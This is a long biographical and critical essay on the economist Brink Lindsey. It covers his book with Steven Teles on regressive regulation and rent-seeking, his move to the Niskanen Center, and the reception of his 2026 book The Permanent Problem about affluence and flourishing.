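His 2015 paper also proposed a way around the deadlock in Congress. He wanted reformers to concentrate on what he called regressive regulation, meaning rules that shift income toward the well-off by keeping competitors out. He thought neither conservatives, who dislike regulation, nor progressives, who dislike privilege, would defend such rules on principle. His four examples were patents and copyrights, occupational licensing, zoning, and limits on skilled immigration. Like the antidumping duties he had fought as a lawyer, these rules protected insiders.

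### The Captured Economy

Lindsey developed this idea with Steven Teles, a liberal political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, in *The Captured Economy* (2017). Lindsey did more of the work on individual industries, and Teles did more on the politics. They replaced skilled immigration with finance, which Lindsey had placed among the "intractable" ideological disputes two years earlier. Finance suits a book about inequality because so many of the highest earners work in it, but including it weakened the claim that disinterested experts already agreed.

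The central concept is rent, which in economics means income above what is needed to bring forth a good or service. Suppose that patients in a small town make 100 visits a month to a practitioner at $60 each, which just covers the cost of providing them, including a normal income for the practitioner. A licensing rule then shuts some practitioners out, and patients make only 80 visits, at $100 each. The remaining practitioners collect

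80 × ($100 − $60) = $3,200 in rent.

The 20 visits that no longer happen were worth more to patients than the $60 they cost. If demand is a straight line, that lost benefit is

½ × 20 × ($100 − $60) = $400.

Patients lose $3,600, and $400 of that goes to nobody. If the practitioners are richer than their patients, the rule has both increased inequality and made the town poorer.

Real price increases from licensing are much smaller than the one in this example. According to Reason's *Getting Crony Capitalism Half Right*, Lindsey and Teles say licensing raises prices by 5 to 33 percent and costs consumers about $203 billion a year. Much of that sum is presumably extra income for license holders, as in the example, so it does not measure lost output.

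| Case | How the rules help insiders | Changes the authors favor |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Subsidies and expected bailouts make risky lending more profitable | Make banks hold much more capital |
| Intellectual property | Patents and copyrights outlaw copying by competitors | Limit copyright to sales of full reproductions; keep the subject out of trade agreements |
| Occupational licensing | Newcomers can't work without a license | Cut requirements radically, even in law and medicine |
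| Zoning | Local rules restrict new building | Set rules at state level that towns may loosen but not tighten |

The finance chapter is mainly about mortgages. In a January 2018 Cato Unbound debate about the book with three other writers, Lindsey and Teles explained that they did not object to helping people buy homes. Congress could have given poorer families money for a down payment, at a cost that voters could see in the budget. Instead it favored mortgage businesses, first savings-and-loan associations and later the firms that package mortgages into securities, and both industries collapsed. Mark Kleiman, a professor of public policy, argued in his 2017 Washington Monthly review of the book that unwise deregulation had done at least as much to cause the financial crisis. Finance therefore fits awkwardly with licensing, where the complaint is that there are too many rules.

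Tyler Cowen pressed Lindsey on patents in *Steve Teles and Brink Lindsey on The Captured Economy* (2017), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Both men accepted an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. Lindsey took this to mean that people will invent things without strong ownership of their ideas. Cowen countered that if the law raised their share to 3 percent, inventors would have 50 percent more to gain and society would give up very little. Lindsey answered that researchers had looked for benefits from the patent system and had found it very hard to show any. When Cowen asked whether patent law was too strict, Teles said, "I think we don't know." Kleiman added that somebody must pay for expensive drug trials, and that the book doesn't explain who would do so if patents were weaker.

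The zoning case is stronger. Local governments usually approve buildings one parcel at a time, and the immediate neighbors, who will put up with the construction and traffic, have the most reason to attend the hearing. People who would have moved into the new homes mostly live elsewhere and may never hear about it. This keeps prices high in the cities with the best jobs. In the exchange, Ilya Somin, the law professor who had doubted the "purge" at Cato, cited an estimate that American output might be 9.5 percent higher if the most productive cities relaxed their zoning to the level of the median city. Max Sawicky, an economist on the left, was more skeptical of such figures. In *A Liberal-Libertarian Unholy Alliance*, Sawicky (2017) pointed out that density has its own drawbacks and that nobody knows how many people would move, but he agreed that suburban zoning segregates people by income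 and race.

### How insiders win, and how to stop them

In the licensing example, four practitioners sharing the rent would gain $800 a month each, while no patient would lose more than $40 a visit. The practitioners have good reason to hire a lobbyist, but a patient who spent an afternoon at the statehouse would lose more than she could hope to save. The book's political argument starts from this logic, which the economist Mancur Olson made famous.

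Lindsey and Teles add that Congress has cut its own expert staff, so members depend on industry insiders to tell them what a technical rule will do. Teles credits this idea to the political scientist Rick Hall, who described lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who are short of time and knowledge. In *Congress doesn't know enough to stop people enriching themselves*, an interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell, Lindsey and Teles also mentioned a subtler advantage, that wealthy lobbyists often share policymakers' education and tastes.

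Many of their remedies follow from this diagnosis. They propose doubling the staff of congressional committees and tripling the money for salaries, so that experts would make careers there. State governments would set up offices to review proposed laws for barriers to competition. Judges would look harder at laws that protect special interests, and philanthropists would fund groups to speak for the scattered public. Congress would also have to vote yes or no on some presidential proposals without amending them.

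Reviewers liked the diagnosis better than the cures. Somin argued that academics had already published plenty of research on zoning and licensing, and that legislators ignored it because they cared more about ideology and reelection. *Reason* warned that votes without amendments would only move the deal-making to the White House. Kleiman thought the authors had neglected voters, and doubted that anyone could beat wealthy interests without an angry public movement.

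Zoning shows how difficult that would be, because many of the people who benefit from it are ordinary, well-off homeowners. In the exchange, Richard Reeves of the Brookings Institution described how residents of liberal Berkeley were fighting SB 827, a California bill that would have allowed buildings of up to eight stories near major transit stops. The bill would have moved the decision from towns to the state, much as Lindsey and Teles recommended, but it died in committee that April.

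### Can rents explain the rise in inequality?

The book's subtitle says that the powerful "increase inequality," but neither Lindsey nor Teles could say by how much. Teles told Cowen that no good aggregate measure existed and that one might be impossible. Lindsey attributed "a significant chunk" of the top 1 percent's share of income to bad policy, which could mean a tenth or a half. He said this came on top of other trends that would have widened the gap even under perfect policies, so the new book added to the argument of *Human Capitalism* without replacing it.

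In *The Real Takers*, a mostly favorable review for *Democracy Journal*, James Crabtree (2018) called the book's evidence compelling but circumstantial. He noted that the book cites work by the economists Jason Furman and Peter Orszag on the most profitable tenth of large American companies outside finance, whose returns on invested capital rose from about 30 percent in the mid-1990s to about 100 percent some two decades later. Rents would produce this pattern, but so would better products or, as Kleiman suggested about concentrated industries, courts that had weakened antitrust law.

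Timing is another difficulty, because Lindsey and Teles admit that surgeons and lawyers already needed licenses in the 1950s, when incomes were more equal. Licensing has since spread to some 30 percent of American workers, but many of the newly protected trades are not lucrative. Sawicky described a dispute in Washington between licensed beauticians and unlicensed hair-weavers, most of them black women with low or middling incomes. Letting the hair-weavers compete freely might be fair, but it would not affect the top 1 percent. Gains from housing also go to a much larger group than the very rich.

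Some rents, such as those earned by unions, reduce inequality. Lindsey and Teles acknowledge that airline and trucking regulation once passed part of the industries' rents on to unionized workers. They argue that rent-seeking has since "moved upmarket," toward richer people. That may well be right, but they also say that nobody can measure rent-seeking as a whole, so it is a judgment about many different rules.

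Cowen asked why companies spend so little to get government favors if those favors are worth so much, a puzzle named for the economist Gordon Tullock. Crabtree puts corporate lobbying at $3.3 billion a year, a small sum compared with the value of the policies at stake. Teles replied that laws are hard to change in the American system, so companies that already have a favorable rule can defend it cheaply. This explains well why old rents survive, but less well why rents would have grown.

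Farrell raised a more basic objection, taken from the writer Mike Konczal. Economists define rents by comparison with a perfectly competitive market, but no such market exists, because governments write the rules of every market. Farrell thought politicians should ask which rules serve the public instead of trying to eliminate rents. Teles accepted most of this and said the vocabulary mattered little. He is right about individual cases, since showing that a licensing board raises prices requires no theory of a perfect market. The lack of an agreed baseline matters much more for a claim about national inequality. On the published evidence, the book makes a better case against particular rules than for rents as a main cause of inequality.

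### The move to Niskanen

By the time the book came out, Lindsey had left Cato for good. He recalls "deep discomfort" at how happily some Cato scholars and many of its donors went along with Donald Trump. Jerry Taylor, a former Cato colleague, had helped found the Niskanen Center in 2015. After the 2016 election, the center decided to start a project against authoritarian populism, and Taylor asked Lindsey to run it.

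The Niskanen Center (2017) announced on July 24 that it had appointed Lindsey vice president and director of the Open Society Project. He was to defend liberal democratic institutions and develop policies for more widely shared growth, on the theory that political stability depended on such growth. A later speaker biography, which lists an event from November 2018, gives his title as vice president for policy. By May 2026, his Niskanen biography listed him as senior vice president.

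The press release still described Niskanen as a libertarian think tank. Taylor abandoned the label in October 2018, in an essay for the Niskanen Center that rejected libertarianism and ideology in general. His doubts had begun at Cato, when he lost faith in the case against action on climate change. He argued that libertarian principles can't explain how the atmosphere works, yet his colleagues fought over the science because they disliked the policies it might justify. He also saw no reason why liberty should always outrank every other value. He recommended moderation, meaning that policymakers should weigh competing values case by case. Taylor admitted that any coherent set of beliefs can become an ideology, so his advice amounts more to a habit of questioning one's own beliefs than to a clean break with ideology. He told Quartz, in *A libertarian think tank just gave up on libertarianism*,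 that he had expected libertarians to be "on the ramparts" against Trump.

Lindsey's break was less sweeping. He arrived at Niskanen thinking of himself as "some kind of modified libertarian" and soon decided that the label no longer fitted. In an exchange with Lindsey in January 2018, Somin argued that voters can't keep watch over a government that does so much, so the way to prevent capture is to have government do less. Lindsey replied that he had made a similar argument 27 years earlier and no longer believed it. He pointed out that countries with higher taxes and spending tend to score better on indexes of economic freedom. He added that big companies bribed judges and local officials in the late nineteenth century, when American government was small.

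Somin replied, fairly, that poor countries often regulate heavily but can't collect much tax, which could produce the correlation even if big government does encourage capture. Lindsey's other argument, that voters would never agree to dismantle the welfare state, doesn't depend on the correlation.

In 2023, Lindsey said libertarians were right that competitive markets are extraordinarily useful and that innovation depends on entrepreneurs' trial and error. They were also right that well-meaning governments can fail badly, and that rulers can commit horrors under cover of good intentions. Their error was "mistaking these partial truths for the full truth." He thought these truths had been badly underrated in the 1960s and 1970s, when a third of humanity lived under communism. But he did not consider smaller government a plausible answer to climate change or the class divide. He also blamed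 slower innovation partly on declining public spending on research.

Lindsey and Teles called their alternative "limited big government," in which government could do a great deal but had to act simply and openly. They contrasted Social Security, which collects a tax and sends out checks, with the tax breaks for private retirement accounts, which few people understand and which mostly help the better off. This was a big change for Lindsey, who in 2006 had wanted most Americans to pay for old age from private savings.

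His main policy papers at Niskanen build on this position. *The Center Can Hold* (2018), a manifesto he wrote with Teles, Will Wilkinson and Samuel Hammond, argues that free markets and generous social insurance support each other, because people accept economic change more readily when they are protected from its worst effects. Jonathan Chait, who had offered libertarians "nothing" in 2006, wrote that the manifesto overlapped with the Democrats in several places and hardly at all with the Republicans. In *Faster Growth, Fairer Growth* (2020), Lindsey and Hammond expanded this approach into a longer economic program.

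*State Capacity* (2021) is about government's ability to carry out its decisions, which the failures of the American response to Covid-19 had put in doubt. Lindsey blamed the right for treating government as the enemy and neglecting the people who work for it, and the left for a style of governing, dating from the 1960s, that lets activists block public projects in court. He asked conservatives to accept a large welfare and regulatory state as legitimate, and progressives to worry less about checking official power and more about whether officials can get anything done.

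## The permanent problem: newsletter, book and critics

Lindsey's policy papers at Niskanen dealt with how rich countries could grow faster and govern themselves better. In his latest book, he asks why so many people in those countries are unhappy even though they are richer, healthier and better educated than anyone before them. He calls this "the permanent problem", a phrase he took from the economist John Maynard Keynes.

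Keynes published "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" in 1930, early in the Great Depression. He argued that the slump was a temporary interruption and that growth would end the struggle for subsistence within a hundred years. People would then face their "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom from economic worry "to live wisely and agreeably and well." He expected the change to bring a general "nervous breakdown," because people would have to drop habits of work and saving that countless generations had bred into them.

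In the podcast *From material abundance to mass flourishing, with Brink Lindsey* (2026), Lindsey told his Niskanen colleague Geoff Kabaservice that he thought that phrase described today's rich democracies well. But he does not accept all of Keynes's picture. Keynes expected people to be working about 15 hours a week by now, and Lindsey thinks his idea of the good life suited an Oxbridge don better than most people. Lindsey also wants a rich society to keep taking on large projects in science and technology instead of settling into leisure. The arts economist Michael Rushton is more generous to Keynes in *Reading Brink Lindsey's The Permanent Problem* (2026) and counts two of his three big predictions as right, including the growth of wealth.

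### From newsletter to book

Lindsey developed his argument in a Substack newsletter, *The Permanent Problem*, which Kabaservice remembers him starting during the pandemic. His private working title had been "The Age of Abundance: What the Hell Happened?", after his cheerful 2007 book about affluence. He says he used the essays to talk himself out of many of his earlier views. In January 2024 he added a podcast, according to Niskanen's page for *The Permanent Problem*. Tyler Cowen and Virginia Postrel, who had both debated him on Cato Unbound in 2007, were among the first guests.

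On June 25, 2024, Lindsey announced a contract with Oxford University Press to turn the newsletter into a book. He published no new essays between that May and the following March, while he rewrote the old ones. *The Permanent Problem: The Uncertain Transition from Mass Plenty to Mass Flourishing* came out on January 5, 2026. Seven of its ten chapters describe what has gone wrong, and the other three look for solutions. Lindsey joked to Kabaservice that this was three times as much prescription as policy books usually offer.

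### What counts as flourishing

The economist Brad DeLong, a friend of Lindsey's, sets out the book's definitions of flourishing in *Assessing Brink Lindsey's "The Permanent Problem"*. A flourishing person has close relationships, meaningful projects and rich experiences. The projects can be paid or unpaid, as long as they demand skill and care. Rich experiences depend on a cultivated ability to pay attention to the world. A flourishing society is inclusive, so that most people have status and somewhere to belong, and dynamic, so that it keeps discovering things and using them to improve people's lives.

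Lindsey deliberately holds society to a high standard. He writes in the book that, compared with the past, "things have never been better," and that more people lead fulfilling lives than ever before. But he thinks a society that expects to progress should not judge itself only by its past. He estimates that the 20 to 30 percent of people in the professional and managerial elite are doing quite well and that most others are missing out.

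### The triple crisis

Lindsey calls the first part of his diagnosis the crisis of inclusion and explains it partly through changes in work. Industrial economies needed huge amounts of manual and routine clerical labor. Ordinary workers could see that they were building the country, and a strike in the steel industry could become a national security crisis. Rich countries have since automated much of that work or moved it abroad, and technological progress now depends on trained specialists. A call center worker may have a cleaner and safer job than a steelworker had, but Lindsey thinks everyone knows that the economy doesn't depend on call center workers the way it once depended on steelworkers.

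His evidence is the growing gap between people with and without college degrees. Marriage, two-parent families and churchgoing have held up among the highly educated but declined among everyone else. The two groups are also diverging in home ownership and life expectancy. Unions and neighborhood institutions that once gave working-class people some standing have largely disappeared.

Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution questioned this history when he debated Lindsey in the August 2026 podcast *Responding to the crisis of liberalism, Jonathan Rauch*. He said most factory jobs were miserable, people hated them, and the lost status had belonged mainly to white men. His colleague Carol Graham finds less hope among white working-class men than in other groups, although they are objectively better off than black working-class men. This is awkward for Lindsey because black workers lost industrial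 jobs too. Graham suspects the difference depends on whether men remember their group's position as rising or falling. Lindsey replied that industrial workers had harder lives but saw their living standards rise and lived in close communities, though some of these were oppressive.

He also has a broader explanation for loneliness. In a poor society, a husband and wife run a farm or a household business together. Children help with the work and later support their parents, and neighbors help each other through bad times. In rich societies, businesses and the welfare state have taken over most of these jobs. Family and friends are then mainly people to enjoy spending time with, and they must compete with entertainment that experts have designed to be hard to put down.

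Marriage and churchgoing have lasted best among the well educated, who can afford the most substitutes for these practical functions. If losing the functions were enough to weaken personal ties, the ties should have weakened most in this group. Lindsey answers that competition for good schools and careers rewards professionals for self-denial and planning ahead, habits that also help hold a family together. His answer is plausible, but it means that the loss of practical functions explains the decline only in combination with class.

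The crisis of dynamism is the slowdown in growth that Lindsey had been studying since his return to Cato in 2012. Since the 1970s, information technology has advanced quickly, but progress in what he calls the "world of atoms," such as energy, transportation and construction, has been slow. DeLong describes the book's evidence as a fall in the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not explained by added labor and capital. Some earlier sources of growth also can't be repeated, because a country can move most women into paid work or start sending most teenagers to high school only once.

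Lindsey attributes the rest of the slowdown to choices that affluence encouraged. People generally dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, and by the 1960s many Americans had a lot to lose. Better communications also made it easier for them to organize against change. Environmentalism became popular at about the same time, when two world wars and the threat of nuclear war had given many people reason to distrust large-scale technology. Lindsey calls the result the "anti-Promethean backlash," after the Titan who stole fire for humanity. As examples, he cites the United States' decisions to stop going to the moon, stop building nuclear power plants, and give up on supersonic flight.

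This explanation is more hopeful than the one about one-time gains, since a country can reverse a bad choice. But if most of the slowdown comes from exhausted sources of growth, faster permits for power plants and housing will help less than Lindsey expects.

The crisis of politics makes the other two harder to fix. Unions, farmers' associations and other mass organizations used to train leaders from their own ranks. Since the 1960s, they have been replaced by professional advocacy groups whose members do little more than write checks. Lindsey thinks this has left two elites, one in business and one in the professions, fighting mostly about culture while ordinary people look on. Following the media theorists Marshall McLuhan and Neil Postman, he adds that the shift from print to video has made political argument simpler and more emotional. Similar populist revolts in many countries support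 his view that the causes are not only American, but they don't show whether media, class or something else matters most.

### Cheaper living and more independence

Lindsey's first remedy is faster progress in energy, housing, infrastructure and food. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's bestselling book *Abundance* popularized a movement that wants government to make it easier to build. Lindsey has much in common with that movement here, but he would go further. In an earlier newsletter essay, *The next level of rich*, he argued that cutting the cost of living was a more promising way to enrich ordinary people than raising their incomes. Housing was his main target, because it took 33.8 percent of American consumer spending, up from 27.2 percent in 1950.

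Lindsey wants basic goods to become so cheap that many people could live off their savings, some of them from their thirties, while others worked the 15 hours a week that Keynes predicted. He presents this as a long-term goal. Halving the cost of housing, for example, would free about 17 percent of the average budget, which is a large gain but far too little to replace a salary.

His second remedy is "economic independence," meaning households and communities that provide more for themselves. Small nuclear reactors, vertical farms and 3D-printed houses could supply a town, and remote work would let people live near their friends instead of their employers. Looser zoning and occupational rules would help. Lindsey calls his vision "highly automated luxury localism," a play on the title of Aaron Bastani's socialist book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*. Large-scale capitalism would continue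 in the cities, and people could move in and out of it.

The two remedies complement each other because cheap living would give people time, and local self-reliance would restore some of the practical uses of relationships. Neighbors who run a farm or a school together have to see each other. The nearest existing models are religious communities, such as the Orthodox Jewish one in Kemp Mill, Maryland, and the Catholic one in Front Royal, Virginia. Lindsey also interviewed Phil Levin, whose business helps people buy or build homes together with family and friends.

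People can already do much of this, but few choose to. Glock (2026), in *'The Permanent Problem' Review*, asked whether capitalism was stopping anyone from planting a community garden, and how many of Lindsey's own circle had moved into shared housing. Part of the answer is that zoning limits what people can build. Lindsey also told Kabaservice that anyone who puts family and friends ahead of earnings has to "swim against the economic tide," with little support from the culture. That explains why a few volunteers may not start a trend, but it doesn't show that most people would want this life if it were easier. Lindsey accepts that it might appeal only to a minority at first.

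### Work and artificial intelligence

Lindsey doubts that everyone will ever have an interesting job. He would therefore like paid work to become a phase of life, as school is now, for people whose jobs offer them little besides a paycheck. In the August 2026 debate he acknowledged a serious problem with this idea. People without jobs have about five extra hours a day, averaged over the year, and the chronically jobless tend to spend them sleeping and watching television. He believes this is why the prospect of artificial intelligence (AI) taking all the jobs horrifies people. His own answer is that people would use the time to raise children, look after each other and be together.

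In *The next level of rich*, Lindsey had named AI, along with cheap clean energy, as a breakthrough that might bring strong growth. He added that such technologies could cut living costs even without a boom in total output. After his book came out, he returned to the subject in *Superhuman AI would bring the permanent problem front and center*, an essay published on February 18, 2026. In March, in *The future of innovation, with Andrew McAfee* (2026), he and McAfee, a researcher at the MIT Sloan School of Management, discussed whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would soon lead to superhuman intelligence. They stressed how much trial and error businesses need to adopt a new technology.

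In April he called the speed and extent of AI's improvement "a major unknown" for anyone trying to predict social change. He wrote this in his introduction to *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), a conversation with his son, who leads a team at the AI developer Anthropic that studies how language models think.

Rapid progress in AI could also change the class divide he describes. Rauch told him about a consultant who had dismissed all but one of his junior analysts because AI did the work better. In Lindsey's account, technology has so far mostly displaced people without degrees. If AI replaced professionals as well, they would lose the careers that he thinks have kept their lives in order, and would also need an answer to the permanent problem.

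### Is the book post-liberal?

Lindsey expected reviewers to attack his remedies, but two of them compared his diagnosis to the work of post-liberals, who regard the liberal order of individual rights and markets as a mistake in itself. Rauch wrote in The UnPopulist's *Let's Not Grant the Postliberal Critique of Market Liberalism* that the first seven chapters on their own would read like "a postliberal screed that outdoes anything by Patrick Deneen," a leading post-liberal writer. Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote in his review, *Michael Strain thinks the struggle for subsistence and the struggle to flourish occurs simultaneously*, that the book is consistent with post-liberal claims that democratic capitalism is exhausted. Both men quoted Lindsey's sentence "To put it bluntly, society is falling apart."

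Lindsey's book reminded Rauch of *The Pursuit of Loneliness* (1970), in which the sociologist Philip Slater also asked why a prosperous America was so unhappy and called for a new culture built around community. President Jimmy Carter warned of a national crisis of confidence in 1979. Then inflation fell, the economy recovered and the Soviet Union collapsed, and Rauch concluded that the trouble had been bad policy and bad leadership. When he reached Lindsey's hope for "another great awakening," a spiritual movement to restore lost virtues, he wrote "Good grief!" in the margin. He still recommended Lindsey's book for its practical ideas and made clear that Lindsey was not joining the post-liberals.

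Strain listed ways life had improved. American deaths from heart disease fell by 66 percent from 1970 to 2022, and violent crime halved over three decades. He thought new drugs and AI had made fears that innovation was exhausted look misplaced. He also argued that Keynes and Lindsey were wrong to treat survival and living well as successive problems. The ancient Greeks wrote serious moral philosophy while they were still poor, and young families today worry at the same time about money and about how to live. In his view, people will never finish solving the economic problem, because they keep adding to what they consider necessary.

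In *Links and some thoughts about early critics*, published on February 5, 2026, Lindsey accused both reviewers of "guilt by association." He agreed with post-liberals about some symptoms, including a suffocating culture of management and an individualism that had turned into nihilism. But they think modern liberal society was a mistake from the start, whereas he sees its problems as side effects of a triumph, the end of mass poverty. He quoted his own description of capitalism as "the greatest engine of human progress ever devised."

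Lindsey thought the real dispute was between two kinds of liberal. Borrowing from Alana Newhouse's essay "Everything Is Broken," he called himself a "brokenist," someone who sees populism as a misguided response to real and serious failures. "Anti-brokenists" replied that every society has plenty of problems, and that only people's ability to live with them had changed. They worried that liberals like Lindsey helped extremists by agreeing with their complaints. Lindsey thought complacent liberals had created the opening that extremists filled, and he pointed out that he and Steven Teles had titled the first chapter of their 2017 book "Rigged."

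DeLong defended Lindsey, calling the reading of the book as post-liberal or hostile to affluence "almost exactly wrong." He compared Lindsey to Alexis de Tocqueville, who observed American democracy in the 1830s. As DeLong reads the book, markets and bureaucracies have made people rich but are too large to respond to any one person, so people also need families, associations and communities in which their own actions matter. In a later post, *The Permanent Problem of the Human*, DeLong called the two reviews "notably bad." In his first post, he explained and defended what Lindsey meant but left his own verdict on the diagnosis for another time.

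Lindsey is right to reject the post-liberal label, because the passages he quotes are incompatible with post-liberalism. Most of Strain's figures measure material progress that Lindsey never denied. His reply does less to answer two other objections. Strain denied that affluence had caused the failure to live well, and Rauch had seen a similar diagnosis lose its force within about a decade. Lindsey's warning that dismissing public discontent is dangerous may be good political advice, but the discontent could have causes other than the ones he names. "Society is falling apart" is also a strange summary of a world where he says more people are fulfilled than ever.

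### Liberals and the good life

Geoffrey Manne, president of the International Center for Law & Economics, objected to Lindsey's April 2026 essay *The progress movement needs a better theory of progress*, and on June 30 Lindsey replied with *The limits of liberal neutrality*. Liberal neutrality is the principle that government should not favor one idea of the good life over another. The issue matters for Lindsey's whole project because he believes that some ways of life do more for well-being than others. Still, much of his program is compatible with neutrality. Cheaper housing and looser zoning, for example, would give people more choices without government telling them which to make.

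By August Lindsey and Rauch disagreed less. In the podcast debate Rauch agreed that governing elites and institutions across the democratic world faced a crisis of legitimacy. He also said that Lindsey and other writers had persuaded him to pay more attention to people's need for meaning. But he wanted to treat the causes as separate problems, and he put more blame on political mistakes, such as the American primary system and the failure to help workers displaced by trade.

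Rauch also argued that liberalism had never promised to supply meaning. In his view, markets, science and democracy depend on families, churches and local groups for that, and churches should answer for their own decline instead of letting liberals take the blame. Lindsey agreed that liberal principles were not at fault, but he maintained that the growth of markets and bureaucracy had weakened those other institutions, even if nobody had done anything wrong. Neither man is religious, but Lindsey found it hard to imagine a cultural recovery without religion.

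They agreed that people would have to rebuild communities from the bottom up. Lindsey admitted that it was "disconcerting" for two Washington policy experts to have no list of policies to offer. Governments can make homes and energy cheaper, but by his account they can't solve the harder half of the permanent problem.
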